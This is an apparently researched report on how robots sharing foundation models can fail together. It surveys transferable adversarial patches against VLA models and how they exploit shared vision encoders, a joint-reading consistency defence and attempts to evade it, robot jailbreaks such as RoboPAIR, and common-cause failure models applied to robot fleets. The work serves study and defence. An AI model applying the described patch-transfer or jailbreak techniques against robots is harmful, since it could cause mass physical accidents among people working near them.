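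Shared robot data may have helped the attack transfer. Lu and colleagues made the simulated-image patch on a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned for LIBERO's long tasks. Of the four OpenVLA-OFT models, the one trained on those same tasks fell from a 94% success rate to 3%, while the other three still averaged 57%. But long tasks also give a robot more chances to go wrong, which could explain the larger drop. The real-image patch, made on a version of OpenVLA without LIBERO fine-tuning, also did the most damage on the long tasks.

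π0 is also harder to disrupt with this method, whatever model the patch comes from. Wang, Li and Xu (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, used UPA-RFAS to make a patch on π0 itself, and π0 still succeeded in 76% of runs. OpenVLA fell to 0.5% when Lu and colleagues tested it with its own patch. Part of π0's apparent immunity to OpenVLA's patch is therefore general toughness rather than distance from OpenVLA.

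Even the six points that π0 lost may have little to do with the patch's pattern. In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) put random patches of the same size in both of π0's camera views, and it lost about five points.

All the figures in the table come from simulation, including those for the patch from real images. Lu and colleagues also tried a patch on a real robot, three times on each of three tasks, and the robot failed all nine times. They show runs without the patch but report no success rate for them. A patch that caused failure only three times in four would still produce nine failures in a row about 8% of the time.

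### Why a disturbance might carry over

Lu and colleagues argue that attacks transfer between models because one model's visual features linearly predict about 65% of the variation in another's.

They then proved what such a similarity would imply. Let Δz be the change that a patch causes in the features of the model used to make it, and Δg the change it causes in another model's features. Suppose a linear map A converts the first model's features into the second's, with an error that the patch can change by at most ε. Then

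‖Δg‖ ≥ σ × ‖Δz‖ − ε,

where ‖ ‖ measures the size of a change and σ is the smallest factor by which A can scale one. A large disturbance in one model must then also disturb the other, unless σ is close to zero or ε is large.

Both exceptions are realistic. The linear formula leaves about 35% of the variation unexplained, so ε could be large, and R² doesn't determine σ. The inequality therefore explains how transfer can happen but doesn't predict how strong it will be. Lu and colleagues also don't name the two models behind the 0.65 figure, so we can't tell from that figure whether related models have more similar features than unrelated ones.

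### Which models share the weakness?

Two attacks from 2026 allow better comparisons because their developers also tested random patches. In *VLA-Hijack*, released in May, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made a patch using one version of OpenVLA. They tested it in LIBERO on three other versions of OpenVLA and on four versions each of UniVLA and CronusVLA, with 500 runs per version.

The other attack, *TAPDreamer* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), dates from October and comes from a different team than UPA-RFAS. It targets world action models, which learn to predict both the robot's movements and how the scene will change. Several of these models reuse the same public visual encoder. The team made patches using only that encoder and a few images from one task, without access to the rest of any robot model. The table gives average success rates in simulation, in per cent.

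| Patch made on | Model tested | What the two share | Random patch | Attack patch | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Three other OpenVLA versions | OpenVLA's original weights | 66.5 | 0.1 | Fu and colleagues |
| OpenVLA | UniVLA | The Prismatic backbone | 93.2 | 26.5 | Fu and colleagues |
| OpenVLA | CronusVLA | Probably OpenVLA or Prismatic weights | 90.5 | 79.0 | Fu and colleagues |
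| Public encoder | FastWAM | That encoder | 81.5 | 0.0 | Lu, Jiang and colleagues |
| Public encoder | DreamWAM, two versions | That encoder | 84.6 and 86.1 | 1.5 and 1.0 | Lu, Jiang and colleagues |
| Public encoder | Motus | That encoder | 82.4 | 10.6 | Lu, Jiang and colleagues |
| A VLA model, with UPA-RFAS | FastWAM | No vision encoder | 81.5 | 76.6 | Lu, Jiang and colleagues |

The FastWAM results are the most informative because they compare patches of the same size from different sources on the same model. The patch made on FastWAM's own encoder stopped it completely, but the patch from a VLA model did little more damage than random noise. Since FastWAM isn't robust to patches in general, the VLA patch probably failed because the two models are unrelated.

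A patch made for either OpenVLA or UniVLA can make the other fail. According to Pang and colleagues, developers adapted both from the same 7-billion-weight Prismatic model, so both started with the same two vision encoders. When Fu and colleagues made a patch using the UniVLA version for LIBERO's object tasks, the four OpenVLA versions failed in 90% to nearly 100% of runs. OpenVLA's patch had very different effects on different versions of UniVLA. With it in view, the version for object tasks failed every time, but the version for goal tasks failed only 25% of the time.

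CronusVLA is probably related to OpenVLA too. In *CronusVLA*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe first training an existing vision-language model, such as Prismatic, to control a robot from single images, then adding a part that combines information from several moments. In their results, they credit OpenVLA for the basic 7-billion-weight version. If the model Fu and colleagues attacked was built on that version, it resisted most of the attack despite its connection to OpenVLA.

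CronusVLA's action head may be the reason, since it produces movements by refining noise in several steps, as π0 does. Pang and colleagues made patches using only a backbone, before any robot training, and tested them on the robot models built from it. The patches could do substantial damage, but they had almost no effect on models whose action heads work in repeated steps, or on models where robot training had greatly changed the visual representation inherited from the backbone. CronusVLA's use of earlier images is a less convincing explanation, because a patch that stays in view appears in those images too.

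A model with this kind of action head can still be vulnerable to attack. Wang and colleagues made a patch using π0 and the VLA-Hijack method, and it lowered π0's success rate from 92% to 21%.

Shared weights predict transfer better than a shared type of encoder. OpenVLA and π0 both have SigLIP encoders, but a patch made for OpenVLA hardly affected π0. Models that used exactly the same encoder nearly all failed together. The evidence about encoder type is thinner because it comes mainly from π0, which is hard to disrupt with UPA-RFAS anyway. The CronusVLA results also show that common ancestry may not be enough for an attack to transfer. The robots most exposed to a common attack are probably those whose makers freeze a supplier's vision encoder, because a patch that disrupts the original encoder will disrupt every copy.

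Attackers who can observe a robot model directly can still attack it even if it isn't similar to other models. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) notes that attacks may transfer less well between models that differ in architecture or in how they represent actions. It presents an attack that can use the target model's output actions instead of relying on transfer from another model.

### How one patch can affect many scenes

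Lu, Jiang and colleagues traced how a small patch corrupts an encoder's output for the rest of the image. An encoder's attention layers mix information from different parts of the image, so a patch can affect areas it doesn't cover. With a random patch, almost all of the change in the encoder's output stayed in the area the patch covered. With the attack patch, about 79% of the change was outside that area, including in areas that showed the objects the robot was supposed to handle.

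The change was also nearly the same from scene to scene. Its directions in different tasks had a similarity of 0.97, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.60 for a random patch. The affected models turn the encoder's output into movements in different ways, but they all start from the same corrupted output.

However, the patch worked only in one part of the image. When Lu, Jiang and colleagues moved the same pattern to another corner, FastWAM's success rate recovered to between 93.5% and 95%. A pattern printed on a wall would appear in different parts of the image as a robot moved, and its position would also vary between robots with differently mounted cameras. One print would therefore be unlikely to disable a whole hall of mixed robots.

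They also report tests on a real SO-101 arm that had to put a banana in a bowl, with 50 trials for each model and condition. The same patch cut FastWAM's success rate from 92% to 0% and DreamWAM's from 80% to 20%. But this report contradicts the paper's ethics statement, which places all the experiments in simulation.

### A weakness without shared weights

Adversarial patches for VLA models often look like robot arms, even when nobody designed them to. Xu and colleagues suggest that the training data is responsible. Most robot recordings come from a camera that watches the robot from outside, so an arm fills much of nearly every image, and the encoder may rely too heavily on the arm's appearance.

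Wang and colleagues tested this weakness by adding a picture of a second robot arm to the simulated scene, rather than a pattern designed using a particular model. OpenVLA's average success rate fell from 68% to 4%, and π0's fell from 92% to 45%. The two models have different backbones, so inherited weights are unlikely to explain both drops. Both had learned LIBERO's tasks from shared demonstrations, which may have taught them to expect a single arm.

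This result matters more for ordinary accidents than the optimised patches do, because factories often put robots side by side. If a neighbouring arm confuses a model in the same way, robots from unrelated suppliers could fail together with no attacker involved. Some models are much less affected than others. In Fu and colleagues' tests, a patch showing an arm raised the failure rate of one OpenVLA version from 16% to 66%, but UniVLA's average only from 5% to 10%. Training on demonstrations with several robots in view would be an obvious remedy to try.

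### Checking the camera against the joints

A patch can change where a model locates the robot in an image, but not the readings from the robot's joint sensors. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues built a defence on this difference. Their program uses the joint readings, the robot's shape and the camera's position to calculate where the arm should appear in the image. It then finds where the model's visual features look like those of a robot.

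The program divides the image into small squares. Let wₖ be the share of all robot-like features that lies in square k, and dₖ the distance from that square to the nearest one where the arm should be. The mismatch is

D = √(Σₖ wₖ × dₖ²).

If all the robot-like features lie where the joints place the arm, D is 0. If a tenth of them lie on a patch 100 pixels away, D is √(0.1 × 100²), or about 32 pixels. When D exceeds a threshold, the program looks for the squares that contribute most to the mismatch and stops the encoder from using them.

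Wang and colleagues measured detection by the probability that an attacked image gets a higher score than a clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. The averages ranged from 0.974 to 0.999 for eight attacks on OpenVLA, and from 0.950 to 0.998 for four attacks on π0. Another method, which looks for unusual visual features, did about as well on most patches but scored only 0.78 on OpenVLA and 0.71 on π0 when the disturbance was a picture of a second arm.

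The defence also restored most of the lost performance. The table gives average success rates, in per cent, in LIBERO with patches made by the VLA-Hijack method.

| Model | No patch, no defence | Patch, no defence | Patch, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 68 | 2 | 62 |
| π0 | 92 | 21 | 89 |

With no patch in view, the defence barely reduced performance. On a real WidowX arm running OpenVLA, the robot put a toy duck in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials without a patch and in 5 of 20 with one. With the defence, the program detected the patch in all 20 trials and the robot completed the task in 16. The test covered one task and one type of attack, and Wang and colleagues did not report the program's false alarm rate on the real arm.

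An attacker who knows about the defence can try to evade it. Wang and colleagues simulated such an attacker against OpenVLA and found that patches that were harder to detect also did less damage, until they were about as harmless as random noise.

The check works only when something distorts the model's perception of the robot itself. A patch could make a model mistake one object for another without altering the arm's features. The check can also miss ordinary errors. A robot that mistakes a clean glass door for an open doorway may still locate its own arm correctly, so the joint readings would not reveal the error.

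Suppliers can also make the encoder more robust. Xu and colleagues retrained OpenVLA's encoder to produce nearly the same output with and without a patch. OpenVLA's average failure rate under their own attack fell from 100% to 66%, while its failure rate without a patch rose by 1.6 percentage points. A 66% failure rate is still far too high for practical use, but a supplier that improved the method could protect many brands at once if robot makers adopted the new weights.

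### Harmful commands

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a language-driven robot accept a harmful command. In 2024, Alexander Robey and colleagues used an automated method, RoboPAIR, to jailbreak three robot systems with different language models. RoboPAIR adapted its prompts to each target, so its success doesn't show that a prompt written for one robot works on another. There is little later evidence on transfer. Pang and colleagues mention an attack that adapts jailbreaking to VLA models but needs access to the target's weights, and *Hidden in Plain Sight* mentions a newer one that makes limited changes to the instruction without such access. Neither establishes that the same prompt works across robots. Robots that get their plans from the same general-purpose model are the most likely to share such a weakness.

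## Do different bodies and workplaces keep robot failures independent?

Robots that run the same model can differ in their cameras, hands, controllers, fine-tuning data and surroundings. These differences are the main reason to expect their failures to be independent. Suppose a shared model misjudges the distance to a shelf. A humanoid that reaches too far may fall over, a fixed arm may close its gripper without grasping anything, and a robot that packs boxes at a conveyor belt may never work near a shelf.

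The strength of this argument depends on where in an action the error begins. Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, surveyed what robots with different bodies can and cannot share. Such robots can share a plan or an interpretation of the scene fairly easily, but each has to turn it into motion with its own joints, fingers and controller. Domae and colleagues recommend that researchers record the stage at which each failure arose, because a success rate alone doesn't show it.

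### Which errors depend on the body?

| Stage | Example of an error | Would a robot with another body repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the instruction | "Clear the empty jugs" taken to mean all jugs | Usually |
| Recognising the object | A full glass jug taken for an empty one | Usually, if its cameras give a similar view |
| Choosing the goal | Deciding to turn the full jug upside down | Usually, if it has the same job |
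| Planning the movement | A path that the arm can't follow | Sometimes |
| Making contact | The jug slips, or the robot loses its balance | Mostly not |

Planning can fail because a robot's controller interprets the model's output differently from the controllers of the robots in the training data, or because a shorter arm cannot reach the target. Contact depends on details even more specific to each robot. According to Domae and colleagues, the same command to move the hand slightly forward can make one robot press harder than another, and a hand with a different number of fingers may need a different grasp to lift the same cup.

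The last column of the table is an inference from their analysis, because they did not measure how often different robots fail together. There are exceptions. A robot with a higher camera might see the water surface when another can't, and slips can have a shared cause, such as a simulator that gets friction wrong.

Errors in planning a whole task probably depend least on the robot's body. Google DeepMind (2026) refers developers to the model card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model with no body, for the known limitations of its planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2.

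Early errors, such as choosing the wrong object, may be a minority of all failures. In *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025), a program tried to mark a particular person's object among similar ones, and a VLA model then moved the arm. In one simulated test, 37.6% of 1,685 attempts failed. The program had marked the wrong object in 13.1% of those failures. In the rest, it had marked the right object but the robot failed to handle it properly.

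A simple model shows what such a split would mean for correlation. Let e be the probability that a shared model misreads a scene in a way that defeats both robots. Let a and b be the probabilities that robots A and B otherwise fail, independently, while moving or making contact. Then

P(A and B) = e + (1 − e) × a × b.

If failures are rare and both robots fail equally often, the correlation ρ is roughly e / P(A), the fraction of failures that begin with the shared misreading. Suppose each robot fails on 1% of scenes and 13% of those failures begin that way. The correlation is then about 0.13. If better hands and controllers remove nine tenths of the other failures, each robot fails on about 0.2% of scenes, but the correlation rises to about 0.6 because most of the remaining failures begin with the shared misreading.

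### The same weights on several bodies

*Dream4ACT* (2026) reports unusually detailed results for one model on several bodies. The model generates a short video of the robot's future positions, and ordinary software calculates the joint angles from it. The developers ran the same weights on five simulated robots, with 50 trials per task on each. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Task | Aloha | Piper | ARX-X5 | Franka | UR5 |
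|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange blocks by colour | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stack two blocks | 10 | 14 | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| Open a microwave | 32 | 20 | 16 | 26 | 24 |
| Arrange blocks by size | 64 | 82 | 56 | 62 | 10 |
| Place a shoe | 98 | 90 | 94 | 4 | 6 |
| Lift a pot | 98 | 98 | 96 | 70 | 0 |
| All 31 tasks | 82 | 82 | 81 | 63 | 31 |

Every robot body did badly on the first three tasks. These tasks account for almost half of all failures on Aloha, Piper and ARX-X5, but only about an eighth of failures on the UR5, which also failed at many tasks the others could do.

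The colour task is the best example of an error shared by different robot bodies. Four of the robots could usually arrange blocks by size, which requires similar handling, so the failure with colours probably arose in recognising the blocks or choosing where to put them. A separately trained version of the model succeeded in at least 90% of trials, so the task itself isn't too hard. Something in the five-robot version, perhaps its training data, seems to have caused the failure on all five bodies.

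The shoe and the pot show the opposite pattern. On the UR5, the software's calculated joint angles put the hand off target by an average of 12 millimetres and 21 degrees, compared with less than 2 millimetres and 2 degrees on the three best robots. The developers suspect that the way they combined two single arms into one simulated robot also contributed. They built the simulated Franka the same way, and it also failed with the shoe, so bodies with similar limitations can fail together too. A real UR5e arm running another set of weights did much better, succeeding in 85% of trials at placing a block and 95% at wiping a plate.

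Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs are Native Action Models*, found an even closer match on two real arms. They trained a model on demonstrations from a six-joint UR3 arm and then ran it on a seven-joint Flexiv arm. The model describes each movement relative to the gripper, and conventional software converts it into joint commands. The two arms' success rates were within four percentage points of each other on all six tasks. Both arms did worst at hanging a cup on a peg, succeeding 37% and 40% of the time.

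If the two arms had failed independently within each task, the correlation between their failures across all six tasks would have been only about 0.1, despite the similar averages. The colour task in *Dream4ACT* is different because every robot failed almost every time, so their failures had to coincide.

### A jug of hot water

Suppose three robots, each clearing a table in a different canteen, share a model that mistakes a transparent jug of hot water for an empty one.

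The first, a fixed arm that loads a dishwasher, turns the jug upside down over the rack and pours nearly boiling water over the counter. The second, a humanoid that carries jugs to a shelf, grips too lightly because the jug is 1.5 kilograms heavier than expected. The jug slips, and the humanoid may lose its footing on the wet floor. The third, a wheeled robot with a force sensor in its wrist, detects that the jug is heavier than an empty one, puts it back and calls a member of staff.

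All three robots made the same error in recognising the object, but their bodies and controllers determined what happened next. Two spilled hot water, and none completed its task. This counts as two shared failures if failure means an accident, or three if it means an unfinished task.

Giving each robot a different depth sensor would not necessarily help, because sensors from different manufacturers can fail on the same glass jug. *DeLTa* (2025) notes that conventional depth sensors often fail on transparent objects, and *TransGraspNet* (2026) attributes the gaps and distortions in their data to light bending and passing through the glass. *TransGraspNet* repairs the depth data and moves liquids without spilling them, but a robot has no reason to carry a jug that carefully if it has classified the jug as empty. A weight check is more useful because it doesn't depend on light.

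Each robot maker is responsible for such checks, and little is known about how well they work. Domae and colleagues sorted 21 groups of methods by where most of the work on a new robot remains, and none fell under safety and recovery. They examined nine groups in more detail and could not find counts of safety stops, human interventions or recoveries for seven.

The workplace affects how often a robot encounters a jug, but not how the model interprets it. A robot that sorts metal brackets may have the same fault for years without consequences. But workplaces can also be alike. If a catering company uses the same jugs in 300 canteens, its robots will encounter them at about the same time every day.

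Robots can also pass errors to each other directly. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes different machines, such as Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid and a two-armed Franka robot, handing over work through a "shared semantic understanding". If the first robot wrongly reports that a jug is empty, the second may act on the report without checking the jug.

### Do errors transfer along with skills?

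Suppliers market single models for use on many bodies. Parada credits "motion transfer" techniques for how quickly Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 adapts to new robots. According to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, the larger Gemini Robotics 2 model ran with the same weights on Apollo 2 with two kinds of hands and on a two-armed Franka robot with a gripper.

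Success still varies with the body. In tests by Google DeepMind, On-Device 2 had a success rate of 75.6% on a Dexmate robot and 53.3% on the SO-101 desktop arm. Google DeepMind doesn't say whether both robots had the same tasks. If they did, the correlation between their failures could not exceed about 0.61, because the SO-101 failed so much more often. But the shared model also matters. With the previous version, the same two robots reached only 33.3% and 6.7%, so a faulty release could presumably lower both success rates.

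Physical Intelligence makes the strongest claim for skill transfer. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learned to fold laundry mainly from light two-armed robots. The company tested it on a pair of UR5e arms, which are longer and heavier and for which it had collected no folding data. The model folded shirts successfully in 80% of trials. Ten experienced human operators, who had also never folded a shirt with those arms, succeeded in 80.6%. On new tasks or new combinations of task and robot, the model succeeded in 60% to 80% of trials, and on familiar ones it often succeeded in more than 90%. Two months earlier, *LAP* (2026) had called transfer between bodies "a significant limitation" of the best VLA models.

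π0.7 did not simply copy the movements. On the smaller robots, human operators often tilted the gripper to take hold of the cloth, whereas π0.7 lowered it vertically on the UR5e arms, which suited them better. The movement changed with the body while the goal and the understanding of the shirt carried over. A mistake about which part of the shirt is the sleeve would probably carry over too.

A skill learned on one robot can help another only if the model represents their situations in similar ways. The model's mistakes about those situations may then affect both robots. This is plausible, but the skill tests don't prove it because they report only success rates.

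Programs that detect failures provide some indirect evidence that robots with different bodies fail in similar ways. *FPC-VLA* (2025) describes one that was trained only on data from Google's robot but also worked on a WidowX arm without retraining. The paper attributes this partly to the program using questions about the task instead of readings from the robot's joints. *FailSafe* (2025) describes a similar program trained on data from Franka arms. When it supervised an xArm 6 running OpenVLA-OFT, success at stacking cubes rose from 56% to 76%. Failures on different bodies are evidently alike enough for one program to recognise and correct, although they need not occur on the same scenes. One program could therefore protect several brands of robot, but they would all depend on it.

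Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, offer the most direct support for independence. They write that vulnerabilities found on one body often fail to transfer to another, because robots differ so much in how they move, sense and interact. But they cite no experiment for this, and their comparison includes drones, cars and micro-robots as well as humanoids. They also write that weaknesses in shared vision encoders spread to every system built on them. The two statements are compatible if the first mainly concerns machines with little in common. In that case, the first is little evidence that two robot arms with the same model would fail independently.

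The later stages give better reason to expect differences. Google DeepMind tested On-Device 2 for collisions and quality of motion on specific bodies, mostly standing two-armed robots, and says those tests don't cover the risks of mobile robots. A maker that uses the model in a wheeled robot therefore can't rely on them to show that the robot moves safely.

### Standardised bodies

Robot bodies may also become more alike. In June, NVIDIA (2026) announced a reference humanoid, a standard design that combines a Unitree H2 Plus body, five-fingered Sharpa Wave hands, an NVIDIA Jetson Thor computer and the GR00T software. It has a stereo camera in the head and cameras on the wrists. Unitree was due to start selling it in late 2026.

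If two laboratories used this design with the same GR00T weights, their robots would view an object from similar angles and grip it with identical fingers. Their slips and missed grasps could then coincide as well, whereas these errors would be largely independent if the robots had different bodies. Apollo 2 can use the same Sharpa hand with a Gemini Robotics model, so a fault in the hand could affect robots running models from different suppliers.

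The effect on working robots is probably small so far. NVIDIA intends the design for academic research, and the laboratories keep control of their training data, so their fine-tuned models may differ. Humanoids such as Digit, Atlas and Apollo still have different bodies. A common research robot would also make correlated errors easier to study, because laboratories could change the model while keeping the body the same.

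## How does a common cause change the worst case for many robots?

Nuclear plants and oil platforms rely on backups. If one emergency valve sticks, a second should close, so an accident requires both to fail. But backups sometimes fail together, for example because the same crew installed both valves incorrectly or both corroded in the same salty air. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The formulas they developed for valves and pumps also show how a fault in a shared model could affect thousands of robots.

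### The beta-factor model

In 1975 the engineer Karl Fleming proposed a simple way to include common causes in safety calculations for nuclear reactors. If λ is the failure rate of one unit, the beta-factor model splits it into two parts:

λ = (1 − β) × λ + β × λ.

In the beta-factor model, a unit's failures either affect that unit alone or come from a shared cause that disables every unit in the group. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a unit's failures that come from shared causes.

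Suppose each of two valves has a 1% chance of being stuck when a plant needs it. If they fail independently, both are stuck with a probability of 0.01%. If β is 10%, the probability is

(0.9 × 0.01)² + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00108,

or about 0.11%, nearly eleven times as high. Shared causes account for more than nine tenths of this figure. A third valve of the same kind would lower it only to 0.10%, because the shared cause would disable that valve too.

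The result depends heavily on β, which engineers have often guessed. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations. They suggested β values of 11% to 20% for valves, detectors and other safety equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in the industry's handbook. For shutdown valves they raised β from 5% to 12%, which would more than double the chance that both valves in the example are stuck. The installations differed widely, and some had no common-cause failures in certain types of equipment. A robot maker therefore can't safely use a β from another industry, or even from another site. Nobody appears to have published one for robots that share a foundation model.

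### When a shared cause affects only some units

The beta-factor model assumes that a common cause disables every unit. This is reasonable for two valves but seldom for thousands of robots. The alpha-factor model, which analysts of US nuclear plants often use, allows for any number of failures. Here αₖ is the fraction of failure events in which exactly k of the m units fail. If each unit has a total failure probability of Q, the probability that one cause disables a particular set of k units is

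Qₖ = [k / C(m − 1, k − 1)] × (αₖ / αₜ) × Q,

where αₜ = α₁ + 2α₂ + … + mαₘ, and C(m − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose the other k − 1 units in the set. The formula comes from a comparison of common-cause models on MIT OCW, the free course site of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

Suppose the records for a group of three robots contain 100 failure events, of which 90 involve one robot, six involve two and four involve all three. The average number of robots per event, αₜ, is then 0.90 + 2 × 0.06 + 3 × 0.04, or 1.14. If each robot has a 1% chance of failing, the probability that one cause disables all three is 3 × (0.04 / 1.14) × 0.01, or about 0.1%. If the robots failed independently, the probability that all three would fail is one in a million.

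An analyst can calculate these fractions directly from the records, but a group of 10,000 robots would need 10,000 of them. The common-shock model needs far fewer numbers. It assumes that shocks hit the group at a rate μ, and that each unit then fails with probability f, independently of the others. The rate at which a shock disables a particular set of k units and leaves the rest working is

μ × fᵏ × (1 − f)ᵐ⁻ᵏ.

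A fuller version adds a second, rarer kind of shock that disables everything. For robots, a shock could be a new type of glass jug arriving in every canteen of a catering chain. Not every robot would misjudge the jug, so f would be less than 1.

### What the safety standards score

IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its guidelines, IEC (2010), include a method for estimating the effect of common causes in hardware. Engineers score a design on questions such as whether the two channels have separate cables, whether they use different technologies and how well the staff are trained. A higher score gives a lower β. β ranges from 0.5% to 5% for the electronics that make decisions, and from 1% to 10% for sensors and actuators.

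A draft of the next edition, IEC (2025), adds methods for circuit boards and complex chips and also covers the shock model. One of its examples is the risk that a two-legged nursing robot will collide with something, but its annex on common causes still covers only hardware.

ISO 13849-1, a standard for machinery control systems, has a simpler test. A design passes if it earns at least 65 of 100 possible points, and the standard's usual calculations then assume a β of 2%. The points include 15 for keeping signal paths separate, 20 for using different technologies and 25 for protection against contamination and electromagnetic interference. A draft ISO companion document uses β in formulas for how often a control system with one or two channels fails dangerously.

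Both standards handle software separately from the reliability of components. For software, IEC's guidelines give tables of development practices instead of failure rates. A guide to ISO 13849-1 by IFA (2017), a German institute for occupational safety, also discusses software safety and component reliability as separate topics.

Software doesn't wear out. Two identical bearings under the same load last for different lengths of time, and a failure rate per hour describes that variation well. A design error in software is present from the first day and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it. If a model mistakes clean glass doors for open doorways, this fault causes no failures in a warehouse without glass doors but could cause several a day in an office. A million safe hours in the warehouse wouldn't show how often the robot would fail in the office.

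Running the same model on two computers protects a robot against a broken chip, but both computers will misread the glass door, so β for that fault is close to 1. A β of 2% calculated from a robot's wiring and components doesn't account for errors in its model. The common-shock model can still describe a design error if μ is the rate at which the triggering scene occurs.

### An example with 10,000 robots

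In an example with invented numbers, five brands each have 2,000 robots at work. Every robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a dangerous error on any given day, so the 10,000 robots together make one such error a day on average. If the errors are independent, the probability of ten or more in one day is about 1 in 9 million, or about once every 25,000 years.

Suppose a tenth of these errors come from a common trigger, so β is 0.1. The trigger occurs on 1 day in 10,000, and a tenth of the robots exposed to it make a dangerous error. Each robot then has a 1 in 100,000 chance per day of erring because of the trigger and a 9 in 100,000 chance of erring for any other reason, so the total is still 1 in 10,000.

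If all five brands run one shared model, about 1,000 robots err together roughly every 27 years. If each brand has a separate model with its own trigger, about 200 robots err together roughly every 5.5 years.

| | Independent errors | Five separate models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average errors per day | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Errors on a trigger day | No trigger | About 200 | About 1,000 |
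| Time between trigger days | No trigger | 5.5 years | 27 years |
| Variance of the daily number of errors | 1 | 21 | 101 |
| Worst day to expect in 100 years | 7 errors | About 200 errors | About 1,000 errors |

The variance measures how far the daily number typically strays from its average. For N robots that each err with probability p, it is

Var = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ],

where ρ is the average correlation between two robots' errors on the same day. With a ρ of zero, the variance is about 1. With a ρ of 0.01, the bracket is 1 + 9,999 × 0.01, so the variance is about a hundred times as high.

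The shared trigger produces this correlation. When errors are rare, ρ in the common-shock model is roughly β × f, which here is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. With five separate model lineages of equal size, only about a fifth of all pairs of robots share a trigger, so the average correlation drops to 0.002 and the variance to 21. This fraction is the Herfindahl index H.

In a population of 10,000 robots, even a correlation of 0.0001 doubles the variance, so a daily correlation of 0.01 is not negligible. It is lower than the 0.3 to 0.5 that researchers have found for AI models answering the same test questions because two robots mostly face different scenes on any given day. The daily figure therefore also reflects how seldom both robots meet the trigger on the same day.

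Knowing β isn't enough to work out the worst case. In the next table, one shared model's trigger always causes a tenth of all errors, and only the fraction of robots that err on a trigger day varies.

| Fraction of robots that err | Robots that err together | Time between trigger days | Correlation ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 2.7 years | 0.001 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 27 years | 0.01 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 274 years | 0.1 |

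Accident records may not reveal the problem in time. If 1,000 robots share one model, there is a 69% chance that ten years will pass without a trigger day, and the daily accident numbers from those years would look the same as if the robots' errors were independent. With five separate models, the chance is only 16%, so regulators and insurers would probably learn about the risk sooner and from a smaller event.

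### What a real trigger needs

To make many robots fail together, a trigger has to reach them at about the same time. A new product could do this if a supermarket chain stocked it in every shop in the same week. A heatwave, a holiday that fills shops with decorations, or a software update could too. A single odd object is much less dangerous. Two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup in Phoenix, but most cars with that software never encountered it.

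The robots also have to be near people, and nothing must stop them in time. The expected number of injuries on a trigger day is

N × e × f × h × (1 − s),

where e is the fraction of robots that meet the trigger, f the fraction of those that err, h the fraction of errors that happen within reach of a person, and s the fraction of those that a person or a safety system stops. Suppose all 10,000 robots meet the trigger, a tenth err, a fifth of the errors happen near someone and safety systems stop 90% of those. The 1,000 errors then cause about 20 injuries. If the robots work behind fences, h is close to zero and the same fault mostly damages goods.

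The value of s may be much lower on a trigger day than on an ordinary one. A safety system that relies on the same vision encoder as the robot's model may miss the same person. If it stopped none of these errors, injuries would rise from 20 to 200. A bumper or a force limit doesn't depend on the encoder, so it should work as well as usual.

A faster response also reduces the number of errors. If the 1,000 errors are spread evenly over a ten-hour working day, they occur at a rate of 100 an hour. Suppose someone needs ten similar reports to recognise a pattern and pause the robots. If all five brands send their reports to the common supplier, it has ten after six minutes. If each brand sees only its own reports, it needs half an hour to collect ten, and by then the brands have had 50 errors between them, which is still far fewer than 1,000. But the pause has to be safe, unlike the outage in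 Wuhan that left Baidu's robotaxis standing in the middle of roads.

A supplier can also limit the damage from a faulty update by sending it to 1% of the robots and waiting a day before sending it to the rest. If the fault appears at once, 100 robots are exposed and about ten of them err. This does little against a fault that appears only in a rare scene, because the first 100 robots will probably not encounter that scene within a day.

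### When clustered harm is worse

If every error does the same amount of harm, clustering doesn't change the expected harm. A single day with 1,000 errors is then as bad as 1,000 days with one error each. Clustering increases the expected harm when each additional error on the same day does more harm than the one before.

Many errors at once can overwhelm emergency care. A hospital that can treat three people with crushed hands in a day may be unable to treat thirty. This depends on place as well as time, since 1,000 errors spread over 500 towns average two per town. A hospital group that has to pause every robot that delivers medicines also has no spare robots to take over. If the robots were split evenly between two unrelated models, it could probably keep half of them running. A robot maker that can pay for one accident a day may go bankrupt after 1,000 in a day, leaving victims without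 compensation.

The public reaction could cost more than the accidents. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, argue that an AI disaster with direct damage of about $100 billion could cost the US economy several trillion dollars over five years. Insurers might suddenly withdraw cover, companies might stop adopting AI and investors might pull out. Trout and colleagues point out that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the collapse of terrorism insurance froze large construction projects and grounded airliners until governments stepped in. Their figure is for a worst case involving AI in general, and a few hundred robot accidents would cause far less damage. Still, customers might stop using robots from all five brands if they learned that all five ran on the same model.

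One advantage of clustered errors is that people notice them. In the example, the trigger causes a tenth of all errors. If those errors were scattered, they would make up about 37 of the 365 errors each year, and investigators might take years to find what they had in common. After a day with 1,000 similar errors, the supplier would look for the cause immediately.

### How much better would a shared model have to be?

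A supplier that serves all five brands can learn from 10,000 robots instead of 2,000 and can spend the money for five sets of tests on one. Its model may therefore make fewer errors than five separate models would. Whether this makes up for the greater risk of rare days with very many errors depends on how much worse harm is when it is clustered than when it is spread out.

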